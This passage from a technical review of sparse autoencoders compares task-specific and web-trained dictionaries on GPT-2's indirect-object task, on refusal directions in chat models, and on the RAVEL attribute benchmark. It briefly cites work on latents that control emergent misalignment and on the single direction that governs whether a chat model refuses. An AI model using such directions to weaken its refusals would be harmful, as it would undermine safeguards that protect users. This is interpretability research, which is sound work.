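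This is stronger evidence for the data view than the extra variance the medical dictionaries explained, because these reconstructions had to preserve the information GPT-2 uses to choose a name. They also had to do so on a sentence template that was absent from the training prompts. A good reconstruction can still mix the three attributes in its latents, which only editing tests for.

### Editing with a few latents

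For the SAEs, a search chooses which latents to swap. Let $p_s$ be the original prompt and $p_t$ its counterfactual. The SAE represents the first by latents $i \in S$ with strengths $\alpha_i$, and the second by latents $i \in T$ with strengths $\beta_i$; the direction of latent $i$ is $u_i$. The search looks for a set $R$ of latents to remove and a set $A$ to add, at most $k$ in total, that bring the activation as close as possible to the counterfactual one:

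$$\min_{R \subset S,\; A \subset T,\; |R \cup A| \le k} \Big\lVert a(p_s) - \sum_{i \in R} \alpha_i u_i + \sum_{i \in A} \beta_i u_i - a(p_t) \Big\rVert_2^2$$

Trying every combination would take too long, so a greedy algorithm finds an approximate solution. With $k = 2$, the SAE edit can remove one latent and add another, as a supervised edit does.

The search runs separately for each prompt, so a dictionary can score well even if it has several latents for Mary, each active in different sentences. A learned mask, by contrast, must use the same set of latents for all prompts. The search also uses the counterfactual activation, which is a strong form of supervision.

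Combination latents could exploit this test. A dictionary with one latent for every combination of IO, S and Pos could swap "Mary, John, Mary first" for "Mike, John, Mike first" and achieve perfect accuracy, because the counterfactual prompt already has the right subject and order. It would have separated nothing. Makelov and colleagues guard against such overwriting by measuring how much of the reconstruction an edit removes. With $f_i$ the strength of latent $i$ and $b$ the decoder's constant term, the weight of a latent is

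$$\text{weight}(i) = \frac{(f_i u_i)^\top (\hat a - b)}{\lVert \hat a - b \rVert_2^2}$$

The weights of all the active latents add up to 1. The combination latent above has a weight of 1. If three perpendicular latents instead contribute vectors of length 3, 2 and 1, their weights are 9/14, 4/14 and 1/14, or about 0.64, 0.29 and 0.07. Removing the first is a large edit, but it may be correct if the attribute accounts for that much of the activation, so its weight should be compared with the weight that the matching supervised edit removes.

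Vanilla task SAEs were poor for editing despite their good reconstructions. In the 2024 version, edits with them could change the order and, to a small extent, the IO name, but these edits needed more latents than edits with the supervised dictionary, and the most successful ones removed more weight. Allowing four or six latents instead of two helped only marginally. Vanilla OpenWebText SAEs were worse, often needing 32 or more changes for a noticeable effect, and at some locations even 32 were not enough. The weight removed often approached 1, which amounts to replacing the whole reconstruction.

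As a control, Makelov and colleagues also trained task SAEs whose decoder directions stayed at their random starting values, so that only the encoder and the constant terms could learn. These were much worse for editing than ordinary task SAEs, which means the ordinary ones had learned useful directions. But the control SAEs did about as well as the OpenWebText SAEs, so for editing this task, directions learned from 250 million web activations were no more useful than random directions with an encoder fitted to the prompts.

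General dictionaries have since shown similar problems on other prompts. In *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026) trained SAEs on web text for Gemma-2-2B and Llama-3-8B, along with versions whose directions or encoders stayed at or near random values. On the causal editing test of Huang and colleagues, these versions scored 0.73 and the fully trained SAEs scored 0.72. In this test, a learned mask may swap any number of latents, and enough random directions can add up to the right change. The GPT-2 experiments limited edits to a few latents, which is probably why they could distinguish learned directions from random ones.

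### Why the vanilla task dictionaries fell short

Makelov and colleagues looked for individual latents that matched individual attribute values. They scored each match by its $F_1$, which combines precision (the share of the latent's active prompts that have the value) with recall (the share of prompts with the value on which the latent is active):

$$F_1 = \frac{2 \times \text{precision} \times \text{recall}}{\text{precision} + \text{recall}}$$

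One location was especially revealing. The queries of a name mover head in layer 10, which determine where the head looks, contain all three attributes. Removing the IO name or the subject's name changes the logit difference by about the same amount, 0.5. The supervised directions for IO names are slightly longer than those for subject names. The researchers trained vanilla SAEs there on 100,000 prompts, with a wide range of penalties and widths, and counted the names for which some latent had an $F_1$ of at least 0.5. At the most favourable penalty, the shares were:

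| Latents | IO names with a latent | Subject names with a latent |
|---|---|---|
| 1,024 | 81% | 5% |
| 2,048 | 82% | 5% |
| 4,096 | 84% | 9% |
| 8,192 | 85% | 10% |

Rarity cannot explain the missing subject names, because every name is about as common in one role as in the other. Nor can a shortage of latents, since 8,192 are far more than the 434 attribute values require. In a test of whether length was responsible, the SAEs found more of the subject names as a growing fraction of the IO directions was subtracted from the activations.

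A simulation reproduced the effect. Each artificial activation was the sum of two random vectors, one from a set of longer vectors and one from a set of shorter ones, with lengths copied from the real head. SAEs easily found a latent for each longer vector but had more difficulty with the shorter ones. The difference was clear when a latent needed an $F_1$ of at least 0.9 to count as a match and disappeared at lower thresholds, so the SAEs had partly captured the shorter vectors. Overlap is a likely cause, since several hundred directions have to share 64 dimensions.

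This is good evidence that the objective is the limiting factor, since the two names occur equally often and matter about equally to the model's choice.

The order of the names has only two values, but the SAEs split it across ten or more latents, each active on a small set of prompts with no evident common meaning. Latents from different training runs and sets of prompts resembled each other more than expected by chance, so the splitting was not just overfitting.

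Makelov and colleagues showed in a second simulation that such splitting can lower the loss even with unlimited data. Each point was $+\mu$ or $-\mu$ with equal probability, plus random noise of variance 1 in each of 100 dimensions, where $\mu$ had length 2. The natural dictionary has one latent for each sign. An SAE that reconstructs nothing has an average squared error of 104, of which 4 comes from $\mu$ and 100 from the noise. Two latents along $\pm\mu$ can recover only the part of each point that lies on that line. The squared length of that part averages 5, so their error is at least 99. A thousand latents aimed at randomly drawn points can also fit some of the noise in the other 99 dimensions. Their total loss, including the penalty, was lower than that of the best two-latent SAE at every penalty tested. SAEs trained on the same data also learned many latents.

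Names also often had no latent of their own. In the output of one name mover head, one latent from an OpenWebText SAE activated on 23 names, many beginning with E, while another activated only on Ashley. Makelov and colleagues think both kinds of training data lead to dictionaries in which most latents represent small, overlapping groups of names. Identifying Mary would then take several latents, so swapping two could not cleanly replace that name.

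The general dictionaries also had readable latents. At the locations studied, each OpenWebText SAE had between 25 and 1,176 latents that matched some description in terms of names, order or gender, and the descriptions were similar to those for task SAEs. The data view's explanation, that latents are missing, therefore cannot fully account for the general SAEs' poor edits.

### Gated and TopK dictionaries

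Because the vanilla SAEs had produced poor edits, the workshop paper *Sparse Autoencoders Match Supervised Features for Model Steering on the IOI Task* (Makelov, 2024) compared them with newer Gated and TopK SAEs. It used a more careful training schedule and a rule that needed little compute to choose which trained SAE to use at each location, favouring those whose edits landed closest to the counterfactual activation. Gated and TopK SAEs generally did best, and TopK SAEs almost matched the supervised dictionary.

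The 2025 version of the main paper includes this comparison. Its TopK SAEs had exactly three active latents per activation, like the supervised dictionary, and each edit exchanged at most two. Vanilla SAEs remained clearly worse than the supervised dictionary, while Gated and especially TopK SAEs were competitive with it. They did best when the search could choose latents separately for each prompt, and less well when the edit swapped the latents with the highest $F_1$ for the old and new values. Some of the success therefore depends on latents that are useful for editing but do not correspond neatly to one name or one order.

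All three types were trained on the same task prompts, so comparing them isolates the effect of the loss fairly well. The comparison shows that better training data is not enough with a vanilla SAE, and that changing how sparsity is enforced can close most of the remaining gap.

It does not show what the newer types would do with general data. The paper's account of its training procedures describes Gated and TopK SAEs for GPT-2 only on task prompts, and its OpenWebText SAEs all follow the vanilla recipe:

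| Type of SAE | Trained on task prompts | Trained on OpenWebText |
|---|---|---|
| Vanilla | Good reconstruction, weak edits | Poor reconstruction, weaker edits |
| Gated | Edits close to supervised | Not trained |
| TopK | Edits closest to supervised | Not trained |

The experiment therefore tests the effect of the data only with vanilla SAEs, and the effect of the loss only on task data. It does not include a TopK SAE trained on OpenWebText. Such an SAE might edit almost as well as the one trained on task data, which would mean that the loss accounts for most of the improvement, or it might fail like the vanilla SAE.

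Filling the empty cells would take some care because the best setting depended on the narrow data. Three active latents are a sensible limit when researchers know that three attributes matter. Web text varies in far more ways, so a TopK SAE limited to three latents would probably mix features there, as Chanin and Garriga-Alonso found when L0 was too low. Choosing $k = 3$ also relied on knowledge of the task that an experimenter studying an unfamiliar variable would not have.

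Artificial data gives some idea of how loss and data might interact. Korznikov and colleagues generated activations from 3,200 known features in 100 dimensions, with 20 active on average, and gave each SAE the correct width and L0. When all features were equally common, TopK recovered 99.9 per cent of them, while BatchTopK recovered only three features and two other recent SAE types did about as badly. When frequencies ranged from about three in a million to six in a hundred, TopK recovered 43 per cent and the other three recovered 7 to 9 per cent, mostly the most common ones. Evening out the frequencies, which is roughly what balanced task prompts do, therefore helped only TopK. If real activations behave similarly, the value of better data depends on the loss, so there is no single answer to how much of the gap is due to each.

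### Other tasks and models

Makelov and colleagues tried their method on two more tasks. In the first, GPT-2 completes sentences such as "The war lasted from the year 1711 to the year 17", where the second year should be later than the first. Vanilla task SAEs did well. Exchanging two latents in each of seven heads gave the same prediction as the counterfactual activations 90 per cent of the time, against 38 per cent with no intervention. The edit had to change only the starting year and had no second attribute to preserve, so this task barely tests whether the SAEs can isolate one attribute from others. The result does suggest that vanilla SAEs struggle mainly when several attributes share an activation.

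The paper's second task comes closest to testing a TopK SAE trained on general data. Both the 33-million-parameter model and the SAEs were trained on TinyStories, a collection of simple children's stories. The prompts describe a child who loves an animal and a sport, and end with "really loved both". An edit to the animal succeeded if the model then ranked the new animal above five others. Supervised edits succeeded on 73 per cent of prompts, close to the 77 per cent from copying in the whole counterfactual activation. TopK SAEs with 32 or 64 active latents could not match the supervised edits, even with eight latents changed. This counts against the idea that a TopK loss is enough by itself, but the paper can't establish whether narrower data would have helped, because it has no TopK SAE trained on the task prompts.

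In *SAGE*, Venhoff, Calinescu and colleagues (2024) extended the tests to public dictionaries trained on general data. On the indirect-object task in GPT-2, supervised edits succeeded more than 90 per cent of the time. Dictionaries with about 32,000 and 128,000 latents often failed to change the subject or the order, even with 16 edits. They also used a task in which the model must continue a repeated pattern of names. On Gemma-2-2B, two edits with a Gemma Scope dictionary of 65,000 latents succeeded on 25 per cent of examples, against about 5 per cent with 16,000 latents. Sixteen edits raised success to between 40 and 50 per cent, well below the supervised dictionary's 80 per cent or more.

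Gemma Scope uses JumpReLU, so general training fell short here too, despite a newer loss. The comparison is somewhat unfair to the SAEs because Venhoff and colleagues trained none on the outputs of single heads. They instead took SAEs trained on the residual stream, picked latents that pointed in a similar direction, and refitted their strengths. Some of the shortfall may come from that step. Venhoff and colleagues also trained no narrow dictionaries.

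A small replication that used only narrow data supports the earlier picture of vanilla task SAEs. In *From Correlation to Cause*, Munigety (2026) trained an SAE with 1,024 latents on GPT-2's residual stream, using 2,000 indirect-object prompts with 16 names. The reconstruction explained 99.7 per cent of the variance, and some latents responded strongly to particular names. But the model was still correct on 98 per cent of prompts when fifteen of these latents were switched off at once. The fifteen accounted for only 31 per cent of the variance, and the most selective latents tended to have the weakest effects. The SAE had 87 latents active on an average prompt, compared with three in the best TopK dictionaries, so many other latents could carry the same name.

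Success rates can be far lower under stricter conditions. *Massive Activations Confound Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) reports indirect-object edits with five latents on eight models. With standard SAEs, the edits succeeded on 0.44 per cent of GPT-2 examples and on no more than 2.73 per cent for any other model. The better of two modified versions reached 12.26 per cent on GPT-2 but stayed below 4 per cent on the other models. These edits start from the SAE's reconstruction, so reconstruction error can make them fail. Makelov and colleagues edited the original activation instead, after finding that edits to the reconstruction worked less well.

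## Refusal in a chat model: chat data against web text

The indirect-object task uses a few sentence templates and a small model that was never trained to hold a conversation. Refusal is a more practical test. A chat model is a base model, which only predicts text, further trained to answer users, and most chat models refuse harmful requests. In an early experiment from 2024, researchers trained two dictionaries on activations from the same chat model, one using conversations and the other using general text, and compared how well each represented refusal. Unlike the GPT-2 dictionaries, these two had the same width and training settings.

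### The refusal direction

A comparison of this kind needs a target that does not come from either dictionary. *Refusal in Language Models Is Mediated by a Single Direction* (2024) supplies one, defined as a difference of means:

$$r = \mathbb{E}[h(x) \mid x \text{ harmful}] - \mathbb{E}[h(x) \mid x \text{ harmless}]$$

Here $h(x)$ is the activation for instruction $x$ at a chosen layer and the last token before the model's reply. The paper reports that the direction $r$ controls whether a chat model refuses. If a dictionary describes the model well, a few of its latents should be enough to reconstruct $r$.

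An SAE's version of the direction comes from reconstructing every activation and then taking the same difference:

$$\hat r = \mathbb{E}[\hat h \mid \text{harmful}] - \mathbb{E}[\hat h \mid \text{harmless}] = W_D\big(\mathbb{E}[z \mid \text{harmful}] - \mathbb{E}[z \mid \text{harmless}]\big)$$

The decoder's constant term cancels, so each latent contributes its own direction, multiplied by how much more strongly the latent activates on average for harmful instructions. This procedure encodes before subtracting, as Mayne and colleagues recommend.

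Refusal is a less clean target than the name of the indirect object, because harmful and harmless instructions differ in subject and vocabulary as well as in whether the model refuses. The test also doesn't require a latent to leave other attributes unchanged. It measures whether a dictionary contains a known direction, which is closer to the cause score than to isolation.

### Two dictionaries for one model

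The model was Qwen 1.5 0.5B Chat, a small chat model from Alibaba. Both SAEs were basic ReLU SAEs with 32,768 latents, trained on 400 million tokens of activations from one middle layer. One was trained on LmSys-Chat-1M, a collection of a million conversations between people and 25 language models, and the other on the Pile. The researchers put both kinds of text into Qwen's chat format, presenting each Pile document as a user message, so the LmSys SAE's advantage can't come simply from having seen the special tokens that mark turns in a conversation.

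On chat data, the LmSys SAE was sparser and more accurate than the Pile SAE. It explained 81 per cent of the variance with an L0 of 57, while the Pile SAE explained 75 per cent with an L0 of 75. This is unsurprising, since each SAE did better on the kind of text it was trained on.

The refusal direction $r$ is a harder test. The researchers calculated it from 64 pairs of harmful and harmless instructions. The LmSys SAE's reconstruction $\hat r$ was much closer in direction to $r$ than the Pile SAE's. A reconstruction can use any number of latents, so they also ranked each SAE's latents by their contribution to $\hat r$, kept the top $k$, and fitted new coefficients to bring the weighted sum as close as possible to $r$. The Pile SAE needed more than 32 latents to do better than a single latent from the LmSys SAE.

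The LmSys SAE's leading latents were also easier to understand than the Pile SAE's. The top one was active at the end of harmful requests, just before the model would refuse. Another was also active at the end of harmful requests, often those involving sexual content, and a third was active at the end of harmless requests. The Pile SAE's top latent was active on special tokens, often at the end of an assistant's reply, and its second was active on line breaks, often in text about chemistry.

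The single Pile SAE latent closest to the refusal direction seemed to represent harm in general. It was active on words such as "bomb" anywhere in the request, while the latent from the chat-trained LmSys SAE became active at the end of the instruction. The researchers explain this with the capacity argument, since web text often covers harmful subjects but rarely contains harmful instructions. The LmSys latent also had a stronger causal effect on refusal.

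Even an SAE trained only on the users' instructions, about 100 million tokens, reconstructed the direction better than the Pile SAE. Its training data included none of the replies, so it could not have learned the direction from written refusals. It was also trained on only a quarter as much text as the Pile SAE, so the quantity of text doesn't explain the result.

LmSys is much broader than the indirect-object prompts. Its conversations include harmful requests but also cover programming, fiction, homework and much else. The experiment supports choosing data in which the variable occurs reasonably often, but does not show that training on refusals alone would be even better.

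### Chat data against a chat model

Chat data and chat models are usually used together, so a general dictionary may fail because it was trained on the wrong text or on the wrong model's activations. To separate these causes, the researchers trained another pair of SAEs on the base version of Qwen, with the same tokens and settings, and kept the chat model's refusal direction as the target.

The SAE trained on the base model with LmSys reconstructed the refusal direction better than the SAE trained on the chat model with the Pile, and it also had a single latent closer to that direction. In this experiment, the choice of text mattered more than whether the activations came from the chat model.

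This comparison of relative size doesn't show that the choice of model is unimportant. Qwen may also be an unusually favourable case. *Feature Drift* (Galichin, Korznikov and colleagues, 2026), a later study of six models, found that dictionaries for Qwen 2.5 base models lost very little accuracy on the matching chat models. It attributes this to the large amount of conversation in the base models' training data. If Qwen 1.5 had similar training, its base and chat versions would differ less than those of other models.

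The same study supports the ranking on other models, at least for reconstruction. Galichin and colleagues trained general dictionaries on base models and measured the share of variance the dictionaries left unexplained. That share rose by about 5 per cent when the test text changed from web pages to chats, and by another 2 to 3 per cent when the chat model also replaced the base model.

The Qwen experiment covers only one small model at one layer, with one training run per dataset and one type of SAE. The researchers did not vary the sparsity penalty or the random seed. They called the work an interim report and were unsure whether the result would hold for TopK or JumpReLU SAEs.

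### Later tests on other models

Yeo, Prakash and colleagues (2025) report a partial replication with a newer type of SAE, JumpReLU, in *Understanding Refusal in Language Models with Sparse Autoencoders*. They took Gemma Scope dictionaries trained on web text and the base model, trained them further on LmSys, and used them to reconstruct the refusal direction of the chat version of Gemma 2 2B. The extra training raised the reconstruction's cosine similarity with the true direction from 0.86 to 0.98, where 1 is a perfect match. The share of the reconstruction's squared length that lies along the true direction, which is the square of the cosine similarity, rose from about 74 to 96 per cent.

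The general dictionary had therefore already captured much of the direction. The two versions were close on ordinary measures of how well the model predicts text, and the chat-trained one was usually slightly better on the model's own replies. Some of the gain may come from longer training, because the comparison was with the original dictionary rather than one trained further on web text. The replication also gives no count of the latents needed for the reconstruction, which was the most striking part of the Qwen result.

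In *Breaking the Block*, Li, Ye and colleagues (2025) made a broader comparison across seven chat models from the Llama and Qwen families. They trained ReLU and JumpReLU SAEs on about 41 million tokens from either the Pile or a mixture of instruction datasets that included LmSys, and tested reconstruction on 5,000 held-out dialogues.

Instruction data nearly always helped, but the size of the gain depended heavily on the type of SAE. At layer 12 of the 8-billion-parameter Llama 3.1, switching to instruction data lowered the ReLU SAE's average squared error by only about 4 per cent, but reduced the JumpReLU SAE's error to about a seventh of its previous value. On the special tokens that mark turns, the error fell by more than half with ReLU and to about a thirteenth with JumpReLU. These tokens matter for refusal because the LmSys SAE's best refusal latents in the Qwen experiment were active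 on them. However, Li and colleagues fixed the coefficient of the sparsity penalty, not L0, so some of the SAEs with lower error may simply have had more active latents.

They also changed how the text entered the model. The usual practice is to join documents end to end and cut the result into blocks of equal length. A token's activation depends on everything before it in the block, so a question about cooking may follow half a conversation about tax. Li and colleagues instead ran each dialogue separately. GPT-4o then rated the latents of SAEs for the 3-billion-parameter Llama 3.2 on how consistent their most active examples were:

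| Training text | Latents with a clear pattern |
|---|---|
| The Pile, in joined blocks | 7.0% |
| Instruction data, in joined blocks | 10.2% |
| Instruction data, each dialogue separate | 21.1% |

Most of the improvement came from keeping the dialogues separate. An SAE learns from activations rather than text, so the right documents in the wrong context can still produce unsuitable training data. None of these measurements involves refusal or any other chosen variable, so they support the data view only to the extent that better latents in general make it more likely that one matches the variable.

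### Feature drift

If the choice of text matters more than the choice of model, a chat model may have few features that its base model lacks. In their feature-drift account, Galichin and colleagues argue that fine-tuning mostly keeps the same features and changes when each one is active. If so, a general dictionary from the base model would still contain useful directions for the chat model.

The web-text dictionaries were TopK SAEs with 65,536 latents and 100 active latents per activation, trained on 2 billion tokens at three layers of each base model. On chat models and chat data, they left about 9 per cent more variance unexplained than dictionaries trained for that setting, even though the latter were trained on only a quarter as many tokens.

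One possible reason for this success is that the two models' activations are nearly the same. To test it, Galichin and colleagues ran both models on identical text and kept the tokens whose activations had a cosine similarity below 0.9, between 13 and 17 per cent of the total. For these they calculated

$$\mathrm{ER} = \frac{\lVert h_{\text{chat}} - \hat h_{\text{chat}} \rVert_2^2}{\lVert h_{\text{chat}} - h_{\text{base}} \rVert_2^2}$$

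with both errors averaged over tokens. A value below 1 means that the SAE's reconstruction is closer to the chat activation than the base activation is, so the dictionary captures some of what fine-tuning changed. The values ranged from 0.3 to 0.7. The latents active on the two activations also differed considerably. The number active in both, divided by the number active in either, was between 0.1 and 0.5.

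Low overlap fits the drift account, but it could also mean that the dictionary represents the chat activations badly. Galichin and colleagues reject this because overall reconstruction is only slightly worse on chat models. But that average covers all tokens, while the overlap figures concern the minority of tokens on which the two models differ most. An ER of 0.7 leaves a good deal unexplained on those tokens.

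Their study of refusal bears more closely on the Qwen experiment. Using the general dictionary for Gemma 2 2B, they looked for latents that were stronger on harmful instructions than on harmless ones. They did this once with the chat model's activations and once with the base model's, then fitted the top $k$ latents to the chat model's refusal direction. The table gives the cosine similarity of the result:

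| Latents used | Chosen from the chat model | Chosen from the base model |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.10 | 0.01 |
| 8 | 0.30 | 0.12 |
| 32 | 0.44 | 0.31 |
| 64 | 0.51 | 0.34 |

Only 5 of the 64 latents appeared in both lists. Some latents learned from the base model had therefore become responsive to harmful instructions after fine-tuning, as the drift account predicts. The direction built from the chat model's latents also had a substantial causal effect on refusal, while the one built from the base model's latents had much less.

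However, the fit describes refusal poorly. With 64 latents, it accounted for only about 26 per cent of the direction's squared length, and no single latent came close. Yeo and colleagues reached 0.86 on the same model with a different general dictionary, but they used its complete reconstructions, to which every latent could contribute. Together, these results suggest that a general dictionary holds much of the information about refusal but spreads it over many latents.

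The drift account and the data view are compatible, because features can survive fine-tuning even when a dictionary trained on web text has no single latent for a particular combination of them. The base-model SAE trained on LmSys supports both, since it matched the chat model's refusal direction well even though it was trained without any activations from the chat model. Galichin and colleagues used only the web-trained dictionary in their refusal study, so their results do not show whether chat data would have produced a more compact description.

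A wider dictionary may be another way to cover what chat models do. In *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* (2025), OpenAI researchers trained a TopK SAE on the base version of GPT-4o, using only pretraining documents. It had 2.1 million latents, 64 times as many as each dictionary in the Qwen experiment. When they applied it to conversations with fine-tuned versions, they found latents for "personas" that control whether the model misbehaves. General data can therefore yield latents that matter in a chat model, though few researchers can train at that scale.

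### Whether refusal should have its own latent

In the Qwen experiment, success means finding one latent close to the refusal direction. This criterion makes sense if refusal is a single direction in the model, which later work has put in doubt. *There Is More to Refusal in Large Language Models* (2026) compares 11 kinds of refusal and finds that they have distinct directions, each built from a shared core of latents plus others specific to that kind.

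*Geometry of Confabulation and Refusal in Small Language Models* (2026) applies a general dictionary from a base model to the instruction-tuned version and finds that the refusal direction splits into latents for style, including hedging, official language, polite phrasing, first-person speech and apology. Only one of these latents produces the usual opening word of a refusal, and the causal effect comes from that word.

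If the direction is a mixture of this kind, a dictionary that needs several latents to rebuild it may be describing the model correctly. A dictionary with one latent for the whole mixture may have learned a combination latent, because the parts so often occur together in harmful requests in chat data. Averaging over harmful instructions cannot distinguish these cases, but an isolation score for each part could. The Qwen experiment shows that chat data yields a latent closer to the direction researchers had chosen, which is useful for finding or monitoring refusals. It does not show whether that latent is one of the model's own variables.

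### Chat-trained dictionaries against linear probes

In 2025, Smith, Rajamanoharan and colleagues at Google DeepMind published negative results from comparing chat-trained dictionaries with a supervised baseline. The task was to detect harmful intent in a user's prompt, whether or not the model refused. The baseline was a linear probe, a linear classifier trained directly on activations from layer 20 of the chat version of Gemma 2 9B.

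The team trained on about 4,000 prompts and tested on 3,850 others from different datasets. Some test prompts were disguised in ways the training prompts were not, including harmless requests that looked harmful. The team expected SAEs to do well on this test because a classifier that relies on one or a few meaningful latents should be less likely to pick up accidental features of the training prompts.

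AUROC measured classifier performance as the probability that a random harmful prompt gets a higher score than a random harmless one. The linear probe scored 1.0 on the training prompts, 1.0 on similar new prompts and 0.999 on unfamiliar kinds of prompt. Classifiers that used a single Gemma Scope latent did much worse. Training the dictionaries further on chat data improved these classifiers significantly but closed only about half the gap to the linear probe. Classifiers that used around 20 latents were nearly perfect on familiar kinds of prompt but still fell short on unfamiliar ones.

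Smith and colleagues also trained linear probes on the SAEs' complete reconstructions, which avoids having to choose latents. On the different prompts, reconstruction lowered a probe's AUROC by 0.048 with the original dictionary and by 0.039 with the chat-trained one. Chat data therefore recovered only about a fifth of the AUROC lost to reconstruction, although it closed about half the gap for classifiers with few latents. It probably helped mainly by gathering existing information into fewer latents, and less by restoring missing information.

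The team tried several ways to make the training more specific. Training from scratch on chat data worked about as well as fine-tuning. Resetting some latents to free them for new concepts made no clear difference, and neither did adding the classifier's training prompts to the SAE's data, even with repetition. This last result is hard to reconcile with the data view, since those prompts contain the variable about as densely as any text could. But differences between training runs were large enough to hide a small benefit, and the added prompts were part of a larger mixture.

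The researchers offer several explanations. Harmful intent may not be a simple function of a few concepts in the model, the SAE may lack some of the necessary directions, or its latents may represent accidental patterns just as well as the real one. They had also used SAE latents to find formatting differences between the harmful and harmless prompts, and removing these differences helped the linear probe as well.

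Marks, an interpretability researcher, objected in a published exchange that the test was unsuitable. He argued that even a perfect decomposition into meaningful latents might not give better classifiers, because a rule that uses few concepts won't necessarily work better on new prompts. A member of the DeepMind team replied that slightly worse performance would have been acceptable, but that a large gap suggests the SAE has not found the right concepts. Marks's objection is a strong reason not to judge SAEs in general by this result, but it has less force against the comparison between the two dictionaries, which faced the same test and differed mainly in their extra training on chats.

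Other work supports the weaker conclusion that SAEs need to be tested against strong baselines. In *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?*, Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues (2025) found that simple methods without SAEs could match several of their apparent successes, including detecting accidental patterns in a dataset.

Google DeepMind reduced its basic research on SAEs after these results but did not abandon chat data. In December 2025, it released a new collection for its Gemma 3 models, with dictionaries specifically for the chat versions (Google DeepMind, 2025). *Gemma Scope 2* (McDougall, Conmy and colleagues, 2025) describes training each SAE on general text and then fine-tuning it for the chat model. The fine-tuning prompts come from two public collections, LmSys and OpenAssistant, but the replies come from the Gemma model under study. This method keeps most of the general latents, so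 researchers can compare the base and chat versions latent by latent.

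## Attributes of cities and people: dictionaries against supervised search

RAVEL, from early 2024, tests whether swapping a latent leaves other properties of the prompt unchanged, which the refusal experiments did not test. It uses attributes whose correct values anyone can look up, and it compares an SAE with DAS and several other methods on the same model and prompts.

### Entities, attributes and splits

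The dataset covers 3,552 cities, 928 Nobel laureates, 986 verbs, 563 physical objects and 799 occupations. Each kind of entity has four to six attributes. A city has a country, continent, language, latitude, longitude and time zone, and a laureate has a field, award year, birth year, country of birth and gender. Huang and colleagues chose attributes that depend on one another to different degrees. A city's country determines its continent, its time zone predicts its country well but imperfectly, and its latitude only weakly predicts its longitude.

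Attribute prompts leave a value for the model to fill in, either at the end of a sentence ("Paris is in the continent of") or in a fragment of structured data. Entity prompts are Wikipedia sentences that mention the entity but don't query an attribute. The base prompt in an intervention is always an attribute prompt, while the source can be either kind. For the tests on Llama2-7B, the researchers kept the entities and prompt templates that the model handled best. It answered 97 per cent of prompts correctly on the 800 remaining cities.

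The data can be split in two ways. The entity split uses half of the entities for training, a quarter for tuning and a quarter for testing, with the same templates in all three sets, so a method trained on Paris and Tokyo is tested on cities it has not seen. The context split divides the templates in the same proportions and uses the same entities in all three sets.

### An SAE trained on entity mentions

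In RAVEL, Huang and colleagues trained a separate basic ReLU SAE, with 16,384 latents, for each kind of entity. They sampled 100,000 Wikipedia sentences that mentioned an entity from the training set and recorded Llama2-7B's activation at the last token of the entity's name, where they would later intervene. The SAE for cities therefore learned only from activations on city names, a much narrower domain than medical questions or chat.

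The table gives disentanglement scores in per cent, averaged over all attributes and all five kinds of entity:

| Method | Supervision | Unseen entities | Unseen prompts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Whole activation swapped | None | 40.5 | 39.5 |
| SAE latents | Attribute labels, for selection only | 48.6 | 46.8 |
| Subspace from a linear probe | Attribute labels | 48.8 | 50.9 |
| Raw neurons with a learned mask | Interventions | 52.2 | 49.8 |
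| DAS | Interventions | 56.5 | 57.3 |
| Multi-task DAS | Interventions, including isolation | 60.1 | 65.6 |

The SAE did better than swapping the whole activation, but leaving the activation unchanged would score about 50. Rarity does not easily explain this weak result, since every activation in the training data came from an entity that has the attributes in question. Training on narrow data was not enough to make a basic SAE perform well.

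Huang and colleagues did not train an SAE on general web text for comparison, so their result does not show whether narrow data helped. Narrow training might have raised the score considerably from a very low level, or made no difference.

Using a classifier to choose the latents may also explain some of the gap between the SAE and DAS. The linear probe, which used the same labels but no dictionary, scored almost the same as the SAE on unseen entities. This suggests that attribute labels are a weak guide to what an intervention will change, with or without a dictionary.

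The SAE also had little training data, with one activation per sentence and about six per latent, compared with roughly 50 per latent for the widest medical dictionaries. The interventions left out the reconstruction error, which could lower the score further.

Finally, the Wikipedia sentences vary the entity without varying its attributes independently. Every mention of Paris has the same country (France), language (French) and continent (Europe), and 100,000 sentences about real cities contain few of the combinations needed to separate these three attributes. The indirect-object prompts, by contrast, paired every name with every other name in both orders.

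### What the chosen latents changed

Scores for individual attributes are more informative than the averages. For cities in the entity split, they were:

| Attribute | SAE cause | SAE isolation | Multi-task DAS cause | Multi-task DAS isolation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Country | 70.0 | 40.4 | 65.6 | 82.7 |
| Continent | 15.2 | 82.5 | 69.2 | 92.1 |
| Language | 5.0 | 91.8 | 51.7 | 86.4 |
| Time zone | 13.6 | 91.1 | 62.4 | 92.9 |

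Swapping the SAE's country latents usually changed the country, but it also changed the other attributes more than half the time. Swapping the latents for continent, language or time zone rarely changed the corresponding attribute. Multi-task DAS was much more often able to change the intended attribute and to leave the others unchanged.

Verbs showed the same pattern. On familiar verbs in unseen prompts, the past-tense latents had a cause score of 77.3 and an isolation score of 16.8, while the definition latents scored 10.5 and 84.3. The SAE had more than 16 times as many latents as the dataset had verbs. If many of these latents stand for individual verbs, swapping them replaces the whole verb, including its past tense, definition and pronunciation. However, multi-task DAS scored only 53.8 on these verbs, so the model itself may hardly separate their attributes.

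The gender of Nobel laureates was a partial exception. The SAE's cause and isolation scores were 63.7 and 71.3 for unseen laureates, its best result for any attribute in that split. On unseen prompts, the cause score fell to 35.0.

The tuning procedure may exaggerate the contrast between attributes. Huang and colleagues chose the number of latents that gave the highest average of cause and isolation. If no set of latents separates an attribute, the highest average may come from changing almost nothing or almost everything, and small differences can decide which. The low cause score for continent therefore doesn't show that the dictionary lacked information about continents. Llama2-7B's activations did contain this information, since a linear probe at layer 7 identified the continent of unseen cities 96 per cent of the time.

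### Why a country latent leaves no work for a continent latent

One attribute entails another if its value determines the other's, as country almost always determines continent. SAE training favors merging two attributes more strongly when one entails the other than when they vary independently.

Suppose the activation for Paris is $w_{\text{France}} + w_{\text{Europe}}$, where the two features are perpendicular unit vectors. As in the ten-by-ten example, a single latent along the sum gives a lower loss than separate latents for France and Europe. In that example, though, combined coding needed 100 latents instead of 20.

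RAVEL's cities have 158 different values for country and 6 for continent. If the two were independent, there would be 948 possible pairs. Ignoring the few countries that span two continents, there are only 158, one per country. Coding country and continent separately needs 164 latents, while coding them together needs 158, so combined coding has both the lower loss and the smaller dictionary. Reducing the dictionary's width discourages combinations of independent variables, but it does not help separate country from continent.

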